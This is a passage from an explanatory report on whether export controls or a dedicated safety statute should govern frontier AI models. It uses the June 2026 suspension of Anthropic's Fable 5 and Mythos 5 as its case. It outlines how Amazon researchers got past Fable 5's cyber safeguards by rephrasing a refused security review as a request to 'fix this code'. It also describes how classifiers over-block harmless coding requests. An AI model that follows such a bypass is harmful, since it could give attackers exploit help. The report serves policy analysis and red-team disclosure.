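# Replacing export-control licensing of frontier AI models with a dedicated safety law

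## How export controls and safety statutes apply to an AI model

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and who abroad may receive them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them for items with both civil and military uses. A safety statute instead places duties on the maker of a dangerous product, wherever its customers live, and empowers an authority to step in when the danger becomes too great. Congress has not passed one for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

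In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control letter to bar foreign nationals from accessing two models made by the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That started a dispute over which kind of law should govern such decisions. Much of the dispute depends on what a government controls when it controls a model.

### Weights, access and outputs

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, describes how developers make one. They design the arrangement of the operations and write it as code, which produces nonsense until the model is trained. To train it, they feed the program large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called model weights, until the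 results improve. Competitors can often look up or reconstruct the code, but producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that make the model refuse, for example, to help with a chemical weapon. Because the weights are a computer file, someone who steals them once can copy them and send them anywhere.

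Most people have only API access to a model, which means they send prompts and get replies over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that these users see neither the weights nor the source code. The model's safeguards stay in place, though they can fail if someone finds a jailbreak, a way to get answers the model is meant to refuse. Rivals can also use access to copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which involves asking it an enormous number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

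Outputs are the model's replies. Most are harmless, but a reply could contain working code for a cyberattack. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) notes that a control might cover the weights alone, the dangerous content a model can produce, or any use of the running model.

Who is affected depends on whether the control applies to a model's weights, access to the model, or its outputs. Suppose a company hosts a model on servers in California. A control on weights would restrict it from installing a copy in a data centre in Brazil, and might keep some of its foreign engineers from handling the file. It would not affect a customer in Toronto who types questions into a browser. A control on access would block her whatever she asked. A control on outputs would affect her only if she asked for an exploit and the model wrote one.

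### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets most of its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The first question is whether an item is subject to the EAR, which cover commodities, software and technology. ECRA defines technology as information, tangible or not, that is necessary to develop, produce or use something, according to Mayer Brown lawyers writing on Mondaq. The EAR can also cover goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, but they exclude published software and fundamental research. Cloud services have mostly been excluded too. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that renting out computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software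 or technology to the user.

The control list comes next, and each entry on it has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090.a, for instance, covers chips with a "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, of 4,800 or more, along with some less powerful but denser chips. Each entry states the reasons for control, which together with the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. BIS can add entries, and Mayer Brown's lawyers mention a holding category, ECCN 0Y521, in which BIS could publish a control on AI models once it had decided which technical features concerned it.

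The intended use of an export can also trigger a licence requirement. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule of this kind that BIS released in November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is equivalent to 2,500 chips at the 3A090.a limit. The rule concerns remote use of chips and does not mention remote use of an American company's model as something it restricts.

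An exporter that needs a licence first checks for a licence exception, which allows the transaction without an application if the exporter meets set conditions. If no exception is available, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under review policies it publishes in advance, BIS presumes approval for some destinations, presumes denial for others, and reviews the rest case by case. It may grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it on conditions, such as guards and access logs at the site that receives the goods.

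All of this applies to an "export", a term with a broader meaning in law than in everyday use. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, it includes any shipment or transmission out of the country. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a chip designer in Texas lets an Indian engineer on a work visa study its controlled design files, the law treats this as an export to India, even if no file leaves the building, because the destination is the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status do not count as foreign persons for this purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. The definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the version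 of a program that a computer executes, as opposed to the source code that programmers write and read.

Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, technology or source code is released through an inspection that reveals it to a foreign person, or through a spoken or written exchange of it. An engineer who talks a foreign visitor through the plans of a controlled machine has released technology, even if the visitor takes no copy. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance for staff at a US physics laboratory, adds hands-on training on controlled equipment. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access is not one, because it reveals nothing. On the Harvard Law Review essay's reading, giving a foreign engineer a model's weights is probably a release. Lawyers disagree about whether answering a foreign customer's prompt is one.

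BIS normally widens its controls by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending an is-informed letter. In the letter, BIS tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for stated transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. The regulations tie such letters to particular risks. Section 744.22(b), for example, lets BIS send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Rozenshtein notes that BIS has sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The company may apply for a licence, but it cannot go ahead with the transaction until BIS grants one.

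### What a safety statute contains

Export controls regulate transfers, while safety statutes regulate developers and their models. In the California example, how the EAR applies depends on whether the customer in Toronto is a foreign person and whether the service she receives is an export. Neither question arises for an American in Ohio who types the same prompt. A safety statute treats both customers the same, and its application depends on how dangerous the model is and how well the developer has contained the danger.

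A safety statute has to define whom it covers. Several laws and bills cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, close to the figure BIS chose for its export control on model weights. This threshold is easy to apply because developers budget operations before training begins, but it is crude because the number of operations only roughly tracks what a model can do.

A safety statute may require the developer to test for catastrophic risk, publish how it manages that risk, protect the model's weights from theft and report serious incidents. Catastrophic risk means mass casualties or very large damage, with thresholds that differ from law to law.

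Lawmakers must decide who judges whether the risk is acceptable. They can leave the judgement to the developer, which knows the model best but profits from its release. They can give it to a public body with technical staff, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests AI models. Or they can use outside assessors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations would assess a developer's risk management.

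If the judgement goes against the developer, the statute determines what the government may do. The strongest measure is an emergency order, which suspends or restricts a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government's power here depends heavily on what officials must find before they issue the order, who must sign it, and how long it lasts. The statute also needs a rule on judicial review. A developer has far more protection if it can reach a judge within days, and that judge may examine the technical evidence, than if it must wait months with its model offline.

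A safety statute can give the government at least as much power to stop a model as an export control does. Rozenshtein argued after the June letter that if Washington intends to decide when frontier models can be available, Congress must supply "meaningful standards and a defined process". Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of models that pose unacceptable risks. He wanted the government to consider third-party assessments when judging those risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

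### From chips to model weights

The first export controls aimed at AI applied to hardware and did not cover models. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the machines that make them, to keep foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI. A year later, it revised the technical limits and added more destinations. In December 2024, it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI training needs in large quantities.

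The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the AI Diffusion Rule into effect on January 13, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for allies and small orders. It also created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights.

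The entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total, but data collection and preparation did not. BIS explained the threshold by saying that controlling smaller models would have achieved little, because their weights were already stored on servers around the world and foreign developers offered equivalents. It also said that technical experts across the government agreed that models above the threshold would make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security. BIS called the number of operations "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

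The exemptions were wide:

| Case | Treatment under the AI Diffusion Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Published ("open") weights | No control, whatever the size of the model |
| Published weights that someone has trained further | No control if the extra training stays within 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training total, whichever is higher |
| Closed weights of a model less capable than the best open one | No control, even above 10^26 operations |
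| Weights sent to a company with its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allied and partner destinations | No licence if the storage site meets set security measures; exception not available in Macau or arms-embargoed countries |
| Foreign staff of companies from those same places | No licence for deemed exports |
| Use through an app or an API | No new restriction |

Outside these cases the exporter needed a licence, and BIS would presume denial unless the weights were going to one of the listed allies or partners. The rule also made a foreign developer's weights subject to the EAR if the developer passed the training threshold using chips that were subject to the EAR. BIS warned American cloud companies that helping a customer from outside the allied group train a model past the threshold was a red flag, because the customer might then export the weights without a licence.

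BIS exempted open weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". Small firms and independent safety researchers used open models, and the best of these were weaker than the best closed models. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody has reason to steal a model that is less useful than a free download. Each time someone published a stronger open model, every closed model below that level would therefore drop out of the control, leaving only the frontier covered.

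BIS deliberately did not restrict API access. Its stated strategy was to control where weights and large chip clusters were located, so that people around the world could keep using even the most advanced models through apps and APIs. Export controls on models thus began as a way to prevent the copying of model weights, and BIS treated remote use as the safe alternative.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported at the time. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts remote use of chips. BIS scheduled the new rule for publication on November 19, when it would take effect, and confirmed in it that nobody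 had ever enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Two other accounts date the rescission earlier. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule immediately on his return to office, and the Harvard Law Review essay says BIS rescinded it in May 2025.

The Harvard essay suggests that Commerce was unlikely to have controlled the two Anthropic models through an ECCN, because BIS had already rescinded the rule that created the relevant ECCN. In fact, by the time of the June letter, BIS had given up enforcing the rule but had not yet withdrawn it. Enforcing it would still not have had the same effect as the letter, which covered both foreign employees of American companies and API users. The rule's control on weights exempted those employees and did not restrict API users.

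### Three meanings of "replace"

A proposal to replace export controls on models with a safety law can mean three things, so people who make it may want opposite results.

If Congress added a safety statute without changing export-control law, developers would answer to two authorities. A company could pass every test under the new statute and still receive an is-informed letter from BIS, on whatever legal basis such letters have today. Officials who could act under either law might well choose the one that requires less proof.

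Congress could instead displace export controls by writing an exclusivity clause into the statute. Such a clause makes one procedure the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a model on stated grounds. It displaces export controls only on those grounds. If the clause covers catastrophic misuse and omits theft by foreign states, BIS could no longer use a letter to stop a model because of a dangerous jailbreak, but could still require a licence to ship its weights abroad. An exclusivity clause limits the federal government, unlike preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A bill can contain either one without the other.

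Congress could instead write export control of models into law. BIS would still run the system through licences, but its power would rest on an express grant rather than a contested reading of older rules. The nearest example is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. It would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, read the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power today. Congress could also set standards, deadlines and a right of appeal in the same amendment. The result would share several features with a safety statute but would still apply only to foreign users and destinations.

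A single bill could also combine these approaches. For example, it could give a safety regulator sole authority over whether a developer may offer a model to the public, and confirm BIS's authority over exports of the model's weights.

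## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. According to the company's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch both off.

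### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. To keep those abilities from the public, the company ran Fable 5 behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. It set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", someone who found a small gap in the classifiers would usually still get only harmless help. A universal jailbreak would be far worse because it opens a whole class of dangerous tasks.

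Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company warned at the launch that someone would probably find one eventually. It also says that the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios's *They screwed us* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters the same, in a report that Dawn carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. An administration official complained to Axios that the company had distributed the model knowing a jailbreak could happen.

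Anthropic and the government were already in court over a different matter. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks on a new contract failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued the Pentagon, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The designation concerned the government's own use of Anthropic's products and was legally unrelated to export controls, but it gave people a reason to suspect the motives behind the June letter.

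The warning came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Fortune (2026) attributes this account to two sources familiar with Amazon. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* relays a report that executives at other companies also raised concerns. When Congress later questioned BIS's under secretary, Kessler, he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had complained. In testimony quoted by S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on BIS's own evaluation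 of the risks.

### The letter of June 12

Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico article reposted by Westfield, gives administration officials' account of the talks. Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, pressed Amodei by phone. A White House official said that they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Amodei defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, but he did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

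How much warning Anthropic had is less certain. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of unsuccessful talks early on Friday, June 12. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Only that source reports the deadline, and Anthropic mentions it in neither of its public statements. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's later commentary, applies the deadline to the letter, saying Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. But by the source's timing, the 90 minutes ended at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived.

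Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and addressed to Amodei, at 5:21 p.m. It was an is-informed letter, so it took effect at once. Bullock (2026), who had read the letter, wrote in *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* that the text was still not public on June 16. Reporters who saw copies have quoted its main terms. Until further notice, Anthropic had to obtain a licence before it exported, re-exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg quoted these words from Lutnick in a report reprinted by News Times (2026).

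Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. According to Reuters, he relied on a power over emerging technologies that Commerce had never used. Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details of the national security concern.

The licence requirement covered far more people than those who posed the risk Lutnick named. Anthropic needed a licence to serve a bank in London or a student in Seoul, just as it would have for a Chinese military laboratory. It also needed one for foreign persons inside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic and most reporters write of "foreign nationals", but the requirement applied to "foreign persons", a term that excludes permanent residents. A researcher at Anthropic with a green card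 could therefore keep working on the models, while a colleague on a work visa could not without a licence. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control might shut out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign persons in the United States, and neither an internet address nor a payment card shows a person's citizenship. The company had no grace period, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

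### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration's fullest public account came the next day from David Sacks, its former AI czar and a co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the start of his post on X. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said the government asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks considered the bypass serious because it made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw.

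That Friday, Anthropic said the bypass had turned up a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without any bypass, and that defenders did this kind of work every day. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic disagreed that a narrow jailbreak should lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

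By June 30 Anthropic had tested the claim and reported more detail. In one case Fable 5 had identified a vulnerability and also written code showing how to exploit it, which the company had not mentioned on June 12. But Anthropic reported that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the vulnerabilities.

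Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, offered some outside support. She had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that the prompts supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation, as Axios reported in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and said that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Both had by then publicly opposed the order. Officials say the National Security Agency checked Amazon's findings, while Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts come secondhand from parties to the dispute.

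The two accounts differ less on what Fable 5 did than on how to judge it. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so Sacks saw the guardrails as all that kept a weapon from the public and found any hole in them alarming. Anthropic argued that Fable gave attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools already offered. Anthropic has the better evidence on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, since it named the models it compared and a specialist who read the findings agreed with its description. That evidence does not rule out that someone could have developed the same technique into something worse.

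The claim that Amodei "refused" to fix the flaw is less well supported. Sacks introduced his post as what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, so he was not describing calls he had been on. The officials who spoke to Politico said only that Amodei wanted more time and information and would not commit to withdrawing the model. He seems to have declined to pull Fable 5 that day, but it is unclear whether he also turned down a request to fix it.

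*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports another possible motive. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. This would fit Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence, but the claim rests on a single unnamed source. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks use of its products from inside China.

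Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth made that harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from his department. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. But two weeks later the White House pressed OpenAI to hold back a model, so a grudge against Anthropic cannot fully explain the order.

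### From the open letter to the "trusted partners"

On Sunday, June 14, a group of security professionals led by Stamos published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to reverse the restrictions. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories that evening. Reuters reported more than 80, and by June 16 there were nearly 150, including people from Nvidia and Adobe. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, and that the problem Amazon had found also existed in other leading models.

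AI Village, a community that runs public exercises in breaking AI safeguards, helped draft the letter and explained its reasons in *On Fable and Export Controls*. It accepted that states may regulate their companies and technologies, and that determined attackers can get past guardrails. But it argued that all large language models share this weakness, so a demand for perfect resistance could not be applied consistently. It also said that attackers were taking less and less time to exploit reported flaws, and that many independent maintainers of widely used software, many of them not US citizens, relied on AI coding agents to keep up. Moussouris warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

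Senior technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, with Cairncross present. A person close to the company told Reuters that the two sides were talking almost every day. The State of AI reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, led the negotiations while Amodei stayed in the background, which people close to the talks thought helped to calm the discussions. Meanwhile, a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

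Lutnick sent his second letter, this time to Brown, on June 26. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The State of AI reports that Reuters put the number of organisations at more than 100, many of them large corporations. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

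The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Commerce had cleared the version with fewer safeguards before the one with more. That makes sense if Commerce was mainly concerned with who could use the model, because it could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. Read literally, the letter also allowed a foreign engineer at Anthropic to work with Mythos 5 while the company still needed a licence to let her use Fable 5. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

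### OpenAI's staged release

Also on June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of customers. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office had asked it to limit the launch, but OpenAI received no export-control letter. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

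Accounts differ on how far the government chose the customers. OpenAI writes in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that the government was approving access customer by customer. About 20 companies took part. OpenAI said that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It agreed to the process because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release while officials worked out the testing framework called for in a June 2 executive order. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

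CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced a public launch for July 9. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given the "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were up to the companies. That statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or with Lutnick's June 30 post, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, which said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

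### The terms of the withdrawal

Lutnick withdrew the order in a third letter, dated June 30 and again addressed to Brown. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports or transfers, including deemed exports, "of the Mythos or Fable models". He based the decision on an updated evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, and on three commitments from Anthropic. The company would look for security risks and address them early, cooperate with officials on how it releases its present and later models, and report malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

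The company had also worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5 that recognises the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, after which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request. As Moussouris had predicted, the change hinders legitimate users, because the classifier more often flags harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

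In its own post that day, Anthropic promised more than reporters had quoted from the letter:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government evaluators early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- When it learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, tell the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
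- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for official testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

It was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Neither side had an agreed scale to refer to in June. The proposed scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

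Anthropic called the industry standard voluntary, but Lutnick could bring back the licence requirement if he judged that the company had broken its undertakings to Commerce. Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers, under a durable and transparent process.

### Whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted

Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's own services, with access through the large cloud companies to follow. Reports on Mythos 5 conflict. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), an August letter from senators published by Senator Gillibrand's office, says the controls were fully lifted on June 30. S&P Global writes that BIS only partially reversed the restriction. Anthropic's post contains support for both accounts. Its July 1 update says access to both models "is now restored", but its June 30 text says that Mythos 5 was back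 only for a set of US organisations and that the company was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad.

Lutnick's third letter ended the licence requirement for both models. After June 30, Anthropic still offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, as it had before the order, but it now discussed with the government which partners to add. Anthropic did not say in its July 1 update whether the foreign partners had regained access.

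## The case for keeping export controls as the tool

Supporters of the June order argue that the Commerce Department already had a power that could stop a dangerous model, and that Congress had provided no other way to do so. Some would leave that power as it is, while others would keep it but require BIS to publish the criteria it applies.

### A power that is ready to use

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out both sides' arguments and calls the government's persuasive. The government argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use item they exist to govern. On this reading, if officials conclude that a jailbreak could give foreign persons dangerous cyber capabilities, they should stop the deemed export before settling the technical merits, because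 they can lift a mistaken suspension but cannot take back an exploit that a foreign intelligence service already has.

Speed is the easiest advantage of export controls to document. On June 12, Amodei joined three calls with senior officials, according to Politico's account, relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. When the calls failed, Lutnick needed only a letter to act, and users lost access to Fable 5 that evening. Rozenshtein notes that using a letter avoids the delay of rulemaking.

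Officials can also act on evidence they cannot publish. If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign military was using a model through front companies, Commerce could cut off access with a confidential letter, without revealing how the agency knew. The June order is a weak example of this advantage, because the finding that prompted it came from a private company, Amazon, and at least one outside specialist has read the finding.

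A letter can also apply to a single model, and Commerce can relax it in stages. In June, Commerce did not restrict Anthropic's other models and cleared Mythos 5 for trusted partners (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). Four days later, it lifted the requirement for both models.

Officials say Anthropic's own conduct forced them to act. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the reported flaw (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler, who heads BIS, also sees a continuing use for export controls. Under the President's June executive order, developers may voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered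 that developers had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if they stay out of the voluntary process.

Some fierce critics of the order still want the government to have a power like this. The blogger thezvi denies in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was any jailbreak, but writes that the White House "absolutely needs the ability" to demand a model's withdrawal for a good reason. If officials assert an emergency, he would give them some deference and then examine their claims.

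He also quotes Katie Moussouris, who says Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed when asked to "fix this code", and the researchers then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the repairs. If she is right, acting before assessing the evidence deprived users of Fable 5 for 18 days over a finding of little weight. Loveless's argument is strong when the possible harm is irreversible and the technical judgement follows quickly, but weaker if false alarms are common.

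### From application to appeal

According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" and explained how, instead of banning exports of the two models outright. Such a licence covers one exporter and the transactions described in its application.

The exporter applies through BIS's online system, describing the item, the recipient and the intended use. Under Part 750 of the EAR, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy then each have 30 days to make a recommendation, and BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through interagency committees, the highest of them at cabinet level. Officials must decide the application or send it to the President within 90 days, not counting certain periods, such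 as when BIS waits for more information from the applicant.

Before refusing a licence, BIS must tell the applicant why it intends to do so and allow 20 days for a response. An applicant that is still refused has 45 days to appeal under Part 756 to the Under Secretary, who heads BIS. In June the Under Secretary was Kessler, who reports to Lutnick. Lutnick signed the letter, so Anthropic would have been appealing to his subordinate. ECRA also exempts these decisions from most ordinary court review.

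This procedure is more careful than the events of June 12 suggest. Three departments outside Commerce examine the case, and the applicant learns the reasons for a refusal while it can still answer them. But those protections apply only to licence applications. Kessler told Congress that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and that such letters do not need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. Lutnick withdrew the requirement after negotiating with Anthropic, so the company got its models back without the departments ruling on an application.

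Licensing also suits some customers better than others, because BIS can study an application to supply a model to one foreign bank but could not do the same for every foreign user of a public chatbot. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026) said his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for $11.7 million and 38 more positions in the licensing unit to hire engineers and technical experts. For evaluating frontier models, he pointed to CAISI, elsewhere in the Commerce Department. BIS would therefore supply the legal power and depend on another body for much of the technical judgement.

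### Conditions that could serve safety

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and some of them would serve as safety rules. For example, a licence could limit access to a list of named users. Lutnick's June 26 letter did this by exempting a list of organisations, which Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes. Under such a licence, anyone who wanted to use the model for an attack would first have to get into a vetted organisation, which would have its own reasons to watch its staff.

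A licence could also require the developer to monitor foreign customers' use, keep logs and report attempted cyberattacks. Lutnick obtained a similar commitment from Anthropic to disclose malicious activity involving its models. A licence condition would define the duty's scope, and breaching it would violate export-control law.

BIS can also require applicants to support their claims with evidence. Its January 2026 rule on chip exports to China and Macau opened some sales to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). The applicant must certify, with supporting data, that its chips fall below stated performance limits and that there is enough supply for American buyers. It must also report how many units it has shipped in the United States. For a model, BIS could ask for the results of jailbreak tests and enough data for CAISI to repeat them. A licence could also make continued access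 depend on how reliably the developer's classifiers block a known jailbreak.

These conditions would apply only to exports. An American who wanted to misuse the same model would not need to be on the list unless the developer chose to apply the conditions to everyone.

### Earlier letters on advanced chips

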